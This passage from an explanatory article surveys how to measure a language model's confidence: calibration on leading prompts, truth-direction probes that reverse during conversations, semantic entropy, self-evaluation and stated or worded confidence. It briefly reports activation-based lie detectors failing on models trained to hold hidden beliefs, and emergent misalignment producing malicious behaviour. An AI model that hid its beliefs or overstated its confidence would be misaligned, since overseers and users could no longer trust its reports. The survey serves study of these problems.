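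| Prompts | Number | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 200 | 180 | 90% | 80% | 10 points too low |
| Leading | 100 | 60 | 60% | 80% | 20 points too high |
| All | 300 | 240 | 80% | 80% | none |

The two gaps cancel, as they did for the easier and harder questions in the example of one hundred answers. To rule this out, the model's confidence has to match its accuracy within each kind of prompt $k$ as well as overall:

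$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c,\ \text{kind} = k) = c$$

Users may have some idea whether their question is easy or hard. But people who ask leading questions often don't know it, because they take for granted the mistaken belief that makes the question leading. As a result, the users who most need a warning see a confidence that is 20 points too high.

Testing on a standard benchmark could make this worse. Most benchmark questions are neutral, so an evaluator would find the model right 90% of the time and conclude that it is underconfident. Raising its confidence to 90% would make it calibrated on the benchmark but 30 points overconfident on leading prompts.

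A better correction would assign 90% confidence on neutral prompts and 60% on leading ones. This satisfies the stricter condition and lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.14. The system would have to recognise leading prompts, and the correction would not change its answers. If the two groups of questions are equally difficult, the leading wording causes the model to give 30 fewer correct answers per hundred, and accurate confidence scores would only reflect that loss.

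## Whether a model's internal signal of truth survives a change of context

A confidence score would help most on leading prompts if it stayed accurate after the conversation had pushed the model into a wrong answer. Some researchers have looked for such a score inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (4,096 numbers in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B). If these numbers differ consistently between true and false statements, anyone who can read them could check an answer without relying on what the model writes.

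### How researchers find a truth direction

The usual method starts with short statements whose truth is known, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and a version with the wrong country. The researcher runs each one through the model and records the activations at the last token, which can draw on everything before it. Each list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A classifier then looks for a flat boundary with the true statements on one side and the false ones on the other. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use logistic regression:

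$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-w \cdot (h - \mu))}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $\mu$ is its average over the training statements, and $w$ is a list of weights that training adjusts until true statements get high probabilities and false ones low. The weights $w$ are the truth direction, because moving the activations in that direction raises the probability of "true". Researchers call the classifier a probe and test it on new statements, preferably on other subjects or in other grammatical forms, since a classifier with thousands of weights can fit almost any regularity in its training set.

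The first well-known version did without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, paired each question with the answer "Yes" and then with "No". Exactly one of the two is correct, so their probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, should add up to 1. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that minimises

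$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The second term rules out assigning 0.5 to every statement. A year later, in *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark went back to using labelled statements and reported directions that carried over from one subject or sentence structure to another.

Truth isn't the only property that one answer has and its opposite lacks. Being what most people would say is another, and a probe may find that instead. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes this point about contrast-consistent search, which can settle on some other prominent feature of the text. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that an earlier probe that had done well on plain statements failed on negated ones. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth and changes little else, so a probe that had learned truth should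 have reversed its output too. Their objection applies to the whole method, because a probe that sorts its training statements correctly may have found something that merely accompanies truth in that set. Its accuracy there can't show that it detects what the model believes.

### Evidence that the signal carries over

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blamed the models for the failure on negation. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. With Llama 2 7B, the probes failed on all six topics. With Llama 3.1 8B they succeeded on four, and with the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, on all six. (Success here only meant an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar.)

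The choice of layer may also explain some of the failures on negation, at least in the 8B model. Poulis and colleagues found that between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities classified nearly all of them correctly but got nearly all the negated ones wrong. In these layers the direction mostly reflected truth combined with whether the statement contained "not". The problem was gone by the middle layers. Bao and colleagues read this model at about layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two kinds of signal equally strong, so they may have read it too early.

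The probes clearly detected something the model had learned. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. Probes trained only on simple statements also worked to some extent on exam questions, trivia and questions about a supplied passage. Putting wrong worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference.

Their most practical test used a probe that had not been trained on trivia questions to filter 20 sampled answers to each trivia question. Keeping only the answers that the probe rated more likely true than false raised accuracy modestly, from 55.3% to 64.1%. Out of every hundred answers, the filter removed about 16 of the 45 wrong ones and 4 of the 55 right ones.

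This kind of transfer fails on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used statements that required counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on two-city statements reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city ones, while a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. Even a small change to the prompt, putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, gave a truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that probes often responded to surrounding sentences that were irrelevant to whether the statement was true.

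### Conversations that reverse the signal

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests whether a model's internal signal of truth stays the same over a whole conversation, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model. The researchers wrote yes/no questions, with "yes" correct as often as "no". Some were general, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others concerned the topic of a particular conversation. The researchers supplied both answers to every question and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", so they could see how the model represented each answer, including the one it wouldn't have given.

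The results are summarised in a margin score. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's raw score for answer $a$ to question $q$, before conversion to a probability, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \left[\phi(q, a^{+}) - \phi(q, a^{-})\right]$$

where $a^{+}$ is the factual answer and $a^{-}$ the other one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probe gives "No" a score of 3 on the vacuum question and "Yes" a score of −2. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changed the scores to −1 and 2, it would subtract 3. A negative total means that, on balance, the probe rates the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

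Lampinen and colleagues first used a prompt in which a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two example exchanges. On this prompt, a direction fitted on ordinary prompts reversed, even for basic science, probably because it had captured which answer was appropriate to give, normally the factual one. They therefore fitted a new direction on general questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. To succeed on both, it had to follow the facts whether or not the model was supposed to state them. They used this stricter direction in the main experiments.

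They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part. One, from an earlier publication, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin for general questions stayed about the same, while the margin for questions on the conversation's own topic fell below zero. The model's answers changed with it, as these accuracy figures show.

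| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so a score of 0% means the model consistently gave the opposite of the factual answer. The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the answer key for consciousness includes as fact that a language model has no subjective experience, which many philosophers would call an open question.

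A live conversation with Gemma on consciousness had a similar effect, so the reversal didn't depend on replaying someone else's words. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the signal swung back and forth as the speaker changed. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the model criticises its own earlier replies. The margin moved a good part of the way back but didn't become positive.

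Fiction moved the signal far less than the conversations did. A story the user requested about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved it. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name moved it somewhat more.

The shifts were a little weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4B version. Larger models may adapt more readily to context, or the smallest one may have followed the conversation poorly. The opposite-day result also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but that model got only 52% of the consciousness questions right to begin with, so there was no reliable signal to reverse.

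Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's output. They fitted a separate direction for this, just before the answer. Adding it in an empty prompt made the model more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions, but adding it after the chakra conversation made the model more likely to answer "no". On the consciousness questions, steering worked the same way in both settings, so a developer who had tested only those questions would have thought the method safe.

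### How far context turns the direction

A passage of text in the prompt can also change the direction that separates two answers. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters: SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They told the model to support a statement or to refute it, with and without a relevant passage, which makes four prompts per statement. One of the two instructions leads to a true completion and the other to a false one. The difference between their activations is what they call the truth vector $v$, and the angle between the vectors with and without context is

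$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{\text{context}} \cdot v_{\text{none}}}{\lVert v_{\text{context}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{none}}\rVert}\right)$$

An angle of 0° means that context does not change the direction. At 90° the two directions share no component, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be about 90° apart.

The angle was close to 90° in the early layers, fell sharply towards the middle, though never to zero, and then either levelled off or rose again. In Llama and Mistral, the fall began around layer 9 and the angle reached its lowest point near layer 15. In the two smaller models, it reached its lowest point later, between layers 20 and 25.

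Passages that contradicted what the model had presumably learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's final layer, a contradicting passage turned the vector 22 degrees further than random characters of the same length, and 13 degrees further than a passage from another statement. An agreeing passage turned it only 2 degrees further than random characters, and 10 degrees less than a passage from another statement. With contradicting passages, the angle rose again in the late layers of every model except SmolLM3, which may reflect a conflict between the passage and the model's memory that the middle layers hadn't resolved.

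These angles are weaker evidence about truth than the name "truth vector" implies. Swapping a statement's true and false labels would reverse both of its vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged, so the measure doesn't depend on which statements are true. It shows how context changes the difference between supporting a claim and refuting it, which is related to truth but could also reflect how the model prepares to argue. The angle also had no consistent relationship with the probabilities the model gave the words "True" and "False". The study is good evidence that context changes the relevant activations, especially when the context contradicts the model's memory, but it can't show that a truth signal reversed.

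### Belief, role or a faulty classifier

The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found could mean that the conversation changed what the model believes. They could instead mean that the direction represents what is true within the current role or text, or that the classifier never measured truth.

If playing a role changes a model's beliefs, the model should keep the new claim when another character speaks, defend it when challenged and use it in later reasoning. The scripted argument already counts against such a change, since few things we would call beliefs reverse each time the speaker changes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the model defends the claims and uses them in later reasoning. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and looked at claims these figures would have accepted but that are false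 today, such as the idea, held by Darwin's contemporaries, that light travels through an invisible ether. After training on 300 in-character answers per figure, the model took on the right identity 98% of the time. But the probe's score for the false claims rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one. When asked "Are you sure?", the model defended 14% of the claims.

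Other kinds of training had deeper effects. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave maliciously in general. In a Llama model trained this way, scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Across a wider set of false statements, the model defended 56% when challenged and used 82% as premises in its reasoning. Training can therefore produce something that behaves like a change of belief, but so far the evidence comes from changing the model's weights, not from talking to it.

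If the role explanation is right, only claims the role bears on should flip, they should flip back when the role ends, and a story should have little effect on a question asked outside it. All three happened at least partly in Gemma, and Lampinen and colleagues favour this explanation, which fits the idea of a chatbot as a character in a script. It also fits the results in *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026). They told Llama 3.1 8B in one sentence to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. Their probes, trained on uncontroversial facts without any persona, mostly stayed accurate on such facts under the personas. For disputed factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the main probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal one and well below 50% with the conservative one.

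The results for historical figures don't fit the role explanation well. If the direction represents truth within a role, the claim that the ether exists should have scored as true when the model played Darwin, and it didn't. The role did have some influence, because false claims that Darwin would have accepted scored higher than comparable ones he would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, where a model playing Darwin needn't agree with them, while Lampinen and colleagues took readings from the model's own answers. This might explain part of the discrepancy, although Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results with the statements in the assistant's message. The two studies also used different models, and Gemma's conversations were partly about Gemma itself. Nobody has yet worked out which of these differences matters.

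If the classifier is at fault, it should also fail where no role is involved. Probes have failed in such cases because of negation, counting, a question placed before the statement, and irrelevant sentences. The opposite-day training removed one misleading cue, but it can't have removed them all. A direction that represented "the answer that fits this conversation, except on opposite day" would pass that test and still reverse after the chakra conversation. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) reports a similar weakness in lie detectors. Detectors based on activations worked on models prompted to lie, but did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which Cooney had verified in the models' written reasoning. Still, the classifier has some connection to truth, because otherwise it wouldn't transfer from simple statements to trivia or remain stable on general facts through a long conversation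 about chakras.

The role explanation seems to account for Gemma's reversals best, and a change of belief worst. Choosing between the role explanation and a faulty classifier is much harder, because "true within the role" and "the fitting answer for the role" predict the same readings in nearly every experiment so far. A useful test would be to add role-play conversations to the probe's training data and see whether any direction follows the facts throughout. If one did, the model would still be separating fact from falsehood, and the earlier probe would have missed it. Lampinen and colleagues trained on opposite-day prompts but not on the longer conversations, so whether such a direction exists remains open.

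### Using the signal as a confidence score

Whichever explanation is right, the probe's output is a poor confidence score after a conversation like the one on chakras. It tends to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones, so a filter that keeps high-scoring answers would keep the wrong ones. Raising or lowering all the scores can't fix this, because their order is wrong. The signal also reverses together with the answers, so it fails when an independent check would be most useful.

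Testing the probe during the conversation on a few facts with known answers could mislead if those facts come from a different topic. With Gemma, the probe would have passed a test on general science while the signal for chakras was reversed. The test would have to use questions on the topic under discussion, and anyone who already had those answers would have less need of a probe.

A more promising option is to take the question and answer out of the conversation and run the probe on them in a fresh prompt. This removes the influence of the role, but also legitimate evidence. If the user had mentioned a stomach ulcer, for example, the probe's score for a recommendation of ibuprofen wouldn't reflect it. Comparing the readings with and without the conversation would at least show whether context had made a difference, and someone could then judge whether that context was evidence or pressure.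 Adarsh and colleagues suggest something similar for systems that retrieve documents, where an unusually large angle in the late layers might flag a document that contradicts the model's memory. They haven't tested this as a warning system, and the angle couldn't show whether the document or the memory was right.

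## Reading a model's confidence from its samples, its probabilities and its words

A probe needs a model's activations, which companies seldom let outsiders read. Users of a closed model get its text and sometimes its token probabilities. Researchers use these to estimate the model's confidence in four main ways. They sample several answers to the same question and check whether the answers agree, ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of "True", ask it to state its confidence as a number, or interpret words such as "probably" in its answer.

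### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

A model that never learned when a bridge opened may give 1932 on one try and 1934 on the next. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call such errors confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

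Their method starts with ten answers to the same question, sampled at temperature 1. A second language model compares the answers and decides whether each one implies the other, given the question. If the implication holds in both directions, the two answers go into the same group. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" end up together because the question supplies what the shorter answer leaves out. The researchers then compute the entropy of the groups, which they call semantic entropy:

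$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability of group $c$ for the question $x$. The full version estimates it from the token probabilities of the sampled answers, corrected for answer length. A simpler version uses each group's share of the samples, so it doesn't need token probabilities, and it performed about as well.

Suppose seven of ten answers give 1932, two give 1934 and one gives 1930. The semantic entropy is

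$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80$$

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms (with base-2 logarithms, the same split gives 1.16 bits). It would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if all ten differed. The semantic confidence in this example is 0.7. If the three minority answers all differed from one another, the confidence would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94.

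Semantic entropy can rank questions from safe to doubtful, but it isn't a probability. Before it can be calibrated, someone has to convert it to a probability using questions whose answers are known. It also describes the question rather than a particular answer, so a user who happened to get 1934 would see the same 0.80 as a user who got 1932.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open chat models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that treated every wording as a separate answer. Some of the remaining mistakes came from how the method grouped answers. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

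The method requires generating ten answers instead of one, then comparing them. A more serious weakness is that a model that always makes the same mistake looks certain, because the calculation measures how spread out the answers are, not whether they are true. If a model gives a popular misconception a probability of 95%, all ten samples will repeat it about 60% of the time, giving an entropy of 0. Drawing a thousand samples would measure the 95% more precisely but wouldn't reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant to catch such cases.

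Post-training probably makes the problem worse. In the earlier example of reward training, the model's probability for its leading answer rose from 60% to 92%, although that answer was still right only 60% of the time. The chance that ten samples would all give that answer rose from 0.6% to 43%.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had models check their own answers. They sampled an answer, then wrote a new prompt with the question, that answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They call the probability the model gave option A P(True). Unlike semantic entropy, it is a number between 0 and 1 for one particular answer. Computing it takes only one more pass through the model, but requires token probabilities, which some providers don't release.

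The models were base models with up to 52 billion parameters. With nothing else in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It became reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included twenty solved examples, each with the right verdict. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination, so they seem mainly to have taught the model how to use the scale. Anyone who copies the method therefore needs some questions with known answers.

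Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also improved results on short answers, but it helped less with computer programs and worked solutions to mathematics problems. For example, if the samples for the third US president include Thomas Jefferson twice and three other names once each, the model can compare James Monroe with the other answers.

Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size had more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were their own than when they came from smaller models. One likely reason is that a model generates answers it rates as plausible, including the wrong ones. Self-evaluation can therefore fail on the same questions as sampling, because the model may also rate a misconception that dominates its samples as true.

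These are old results about base models. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on chat models, with up to twenty solved examples, and it reached an AUROC of 0.698, well below semantic entropy. It did improve with model size, and they thought it might become more competitive in very capable models.

### Confidence stated as a number

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number takes the least computation of these methods. The model writes an answer and the probability that it is correct, which adds only a few tokens to the output.

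In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence levels chat models stated were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, cite two studies from 2024 with contrary results. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among samples was a better signal than stated confidence, and Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities were better on less common questions.

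Overconfidence has since become the usual finding. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes modern models as often systematically overconfident. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters were simply asked to state their confidence as a percentage. They gave nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Even among the 15 frontier models in *ConfidenceBench*, several had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and states the matching confidence. With four options, this baseline states 25% every time and scores 0.1875.

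A model that writes "0.9" after nearly every answer may still hold finer information in its token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to recover it. The text up to "0." is already in place, and the researcher reads the probability $P(d)$ of each digit $d$ that could come next:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

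The 0.05 puts each digit at the middle of its range. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the confidence is 0.88. Another answer for which the model also writes "0.9" might come out at 0.94, so the two answers no longer tie.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent study of confidence stated as a plain number. In September 2026, they tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 questions from TriviaQA, having each model return a short answer and a confidence together. They dropped one question, about the origin of French fries, because its answer was disputed. Of the remaining 99, DeepSeek Flash got 90 right and Sonnet 5 got 91.

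Stated confidence did very well. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.029 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.048 for Sonnet 5, and its AUROC was 0.956 and 0.937. But these figures depend on only nine wrong answers from DeepSeek and eight from Sonnet. Moving one of DeepSeek's errors from the bottom of its confidence ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by about 0.11. The questions were also so easy that stating 90% confidence for every answer would have looked almost perfectly calibrated. The result may not hold for harder material, where tests have found GPT-5.6 Sol badly overconfident.

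Automatic marking against the answer key overcounted the models' errors. It found 14 for DeepSeek Flash and 12 for Sonnet 5, but when Meyer and colleagues read through them, four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's were correct. In one case, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the generated answer of eight was right. A faulty key makes a model look overconfident because it marks confident, correct answers as wrong. This may explain some of the overconfidence reported in older studies, particularly where the models were accurate and nobody checked the errors by hand.

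### When the number is only a phrase

People don't use percentages very precisely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on rounding, which finds that speakers say 50 when the figure is 47, treat multiples of five as round numbers, and use round numbers partly to avoid committing to an exact value. A model trained on what people write could use "90%" the way people use "pretty sure", without anything in its processing that corresponds to a 90% probability.

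Meyer and colleagues tested whether rewording the request changes a model's stated confidence in the same answer. They asked again about the same 99 answers, once on a scale from 0 to 100 and once for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. The scores were fairly stable, moving by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, but the wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. A system that shows only answers above that threshold would therefore show or withhold some of them depending on how it asked for confidence.

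Another test is to keep the question fixed and change the answer. Kim and Kang supplied the answers and had five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters write only the probability. Stated confidence barely separated a correct answer from a plausible wrong one that another model had given. It also varied with which accepted form of the correct answer the models were given. In these models, stated confidence seems to depend more on the kind of question and answer than on whether the answer is right.

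Evidence from inside models is mixed on whether their stated confidence draws on what they know about their accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites an experiment in which a model worked out its confidence while producing the answer, stored it at nearby tokens and retrieved it when asked. The stored information explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, so the stated confidence was more than a choice of words. But the paper also cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the direction in the activations for stated confidence was at right angles to the one for calibration. A model could therefore have useful information about its accuracy that it doesn't use when stating its confidence.

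A high AUROC, like the ones for DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5, shows that a model's confidence is related to whether its answers are correct. It doesn't show that the model has information about its own knowledge, because the model might just recognise questions that are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues investigated this with a different method, training an extra output to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. So some of the signal was specific to the model, but general difficulty could account for a good part of it.

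The source of a confidence score matters little to someone who only wants to know which answers to check, as long as the score matches how often the answers are correct. It matters more when a model is weak in an area that most people find easy, because a score based on general difficulty would then be too high.

### Confidence stated in words

Most answers give no numerical confidence, so readers see only "probably", "I think" or no hedge at all. Researchers can compare these words with how often the answers are right, as they do with numbers. They can also check how well the words match the model's measured confidence, regardless of whether the answer is correct. This match is called faithful calibration.

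The usual measure comes from work by Yona and colleagues in 2024. For an answer with $n$ claims, let $d_i$ be how decisive claim $i$ sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1, and $k_i$ the model's measured confidence in it. The faithfulness of the answer is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - k_i|$$

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measure $k_i$, the model's confidence in a claim, by sampling more answers to the same question and taking the share that don't contradict the claim. Suppose a model writes "It almost certainly opened in 1932", which readers judge 90% decisive, and four of ten further samples give another year. The model's measured confidence is 0.6, so the gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.3 and $F$ is 0.7. A model that states a misconception without hedging and repeats it in every sample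 gets a perfect 1, so a model can be faithfully calibrated and still be consistently wrong.

Older models often sounded much surer than they were. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, studied a model's explanations of whether political statements were true. How assertive the explanations sounded was only weakly related to the model's measured certainty, and the wording was still highly assertive when certainty was low.

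All such comparisons are difficult because people disagree about what the words mean. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which "possible" meant anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Readers take it to mean a higher chance when the outcome is severe, such as deafness, than when it is equally common but mild, such as insomnia. Speakers also hedge to be polite or to avoid blame. A model that learned to hedge from human writing has learned all these uses, many of which have little to do with probability.

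Liu and Cohan therefore tried a more lenient test of whether each model used hedges consistently. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but always at the same level of confidence. Readers could then interpret its hedges using a table of the confidence each one represents. Liu and Cohan had 13 models answer questions from 11 datasets, with at most one hedge per sentence. For each hedge, they averaged the measured confidence of the sentences containing it, then checked whether that average held for new questions.

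The meaning of a model's hedges held fairly well within a dataset. Depending on the model, the average was off by 0.08 to 0.16 for new questions from the same dataset, but by 0.12 to 0.29 for questions from other datasets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A table of meanings compiled from trivia questions would therefore be a poor guide to the same model's hedges about medicine.

Average confidence also differed little between phrases. Within a dataset, its standard deviation across phrases was only 8% to 29% of the mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors of any model, but its phrases were also among the closest together in average confidence. If every hedge goes with about the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, but readers learn almost nothing about it from which hedge the model uses.

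In 11 of the 13 models, the order of the phrases from least to most confident was largely the same across datasets, with rank correlations of at least 0.68. Much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though the small Qwen3 1.7B was unaffected. A reader can therefore learn much more from whether these models hedge than from whether they choose "likely" or "possibly".

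Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared what models and people mean by phrases that express confidence. They compiled the human meanings of 115 phrases from earlier surveys, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then prompted models with a list of such phrases and searched for the value of each phrase that best predicted whether answers containing it were correct. The table shows some of the values for GPT-4o on science questions.

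| Phrase | People | GPT-4o (fitted) |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

These results suggest that "very likely" from GPT-4o is a sign that the answer may be wrong, more so than "I think". The fitted values are not the probabilities GPT-4o would assign to the phrases if asked, and they probably aren't frequencies either, so they don't show that it is always wrong when it writes "likely". The published values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and each is a multiple of 1/31, which looks more like rescaled ranks or the result of very few examples. The order of the phrases is more believable than the numbers, but GPT-4o is an old model.

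Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's hedges by what people mean by them, and on the science questions these scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than semantic entropy did. On school mathematics the AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance, and replacing the human meanings with fitted values raised it to about 0.6. Fitting requires a few hundred questions with known answers, so it loses one of the main advantages of verbal hedges, that readers can understand them without preparation.

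### The methods on the same answers

Studies that compare several methods differ on which best separates right answers from wrong ones. The table gives AUROC values, which can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the questions and models differ.

| Study and models | Samples | Self-evaluation | Stated number | Words | Answer's token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, six older chat models | 0.79 | 0.70 | – | – | – |
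| Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Meyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Kim and Kang, five small open models | – | – | 0.70 | – | 0.57 to 0.76 |
| Duan and colleagues, GPT-4o on science questions | – | – | – | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Sampling did better than the alternatives in Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 test and worse in Meyer and colleagues' 2026 test, but the two tests used different methods. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples and grouped them by meaning. Meyer and colleagues drew three and matched them by wording, so a rephrased answer could count as disagreement. Their method also allowed only four possible scores, so many answers tied. A better matching rule still wouldn't detect errors that the model repeats. All three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's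 eight.

The self-evaluation column also covers two procedures. Kadavath and colleagues read the probability of "True" from the model's token probabilities. Meyer and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they asked the model in a second request to give the probability of "True" as a number. This is closer to asking the model to state its confidence again than to the method of Kadavath and colleagues.

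For DeepSeek Flash, that second opinion discriminated well between right and wrong answers (AUROC 0.92) but was badly calibrated. Its confidence averaged 0.78, although 91% of the answers were right. Its Brier score was 0.132, worse than the 0.083 that a constant confidence of 91% would have given. Its ECE was 0.133, compared with 0.075 for Sonnet's second opinion. Agreement among samples had an ECE of 0.064 for DeepSeek and 0.144 for Sonnet. Averaging the stated confidence with the agreement score improved DeepSeek's discrimination a little and worsened Sonnet's, but neither change was statistically reliable.

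The ECE of semantic entropy depends almost entirely on how the entropy is converted to a probability. Duan and colleagues first mapped the entropies to the range from 0 to 1, which gave an average ECE of 0.67 for GPT-4o. When they instead fitted a curve from entropy to observed accuracy, the ECE dropped to 0.05. The same curve-fitting lowered the ECE of the hedges from 0.13 to 0.03. Because the gap between the two methods nearly disappeared after this correction, the original gap is weak evidence that one method is better.

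Kim and Kang offer an explanation for the older disagreements between stated confidence and token probabilities. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on it fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probabilities. With only the bare question before the answer, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. With the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence, token probabilities averaged 0.76 and outperformed stated confidence. The better signal clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, not from where the answer began.

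The token probabilities had an ECE of 0.31 in both settings, but the errors were mostly in opposite directions. After the bare question, the probabilities averaged 0.15 and were usually too low. After the original prompt, they averaged 0.73 and were too high in every combination. Two papers that each tested only one setting could therefore report their results accurately and still reach opposite conclusions about whether models are overconfident.

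For short factual questions to a strong current model, the confidence number stated with the answer seems the best choice, since it takes almost no extra computation and did about as well as any other measure. That judgement is based on two models and 17 wrong answers. With small models, the stated number is much less useful, and token probabilities from the original prompt seem better where available.

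### Long answers with many claims

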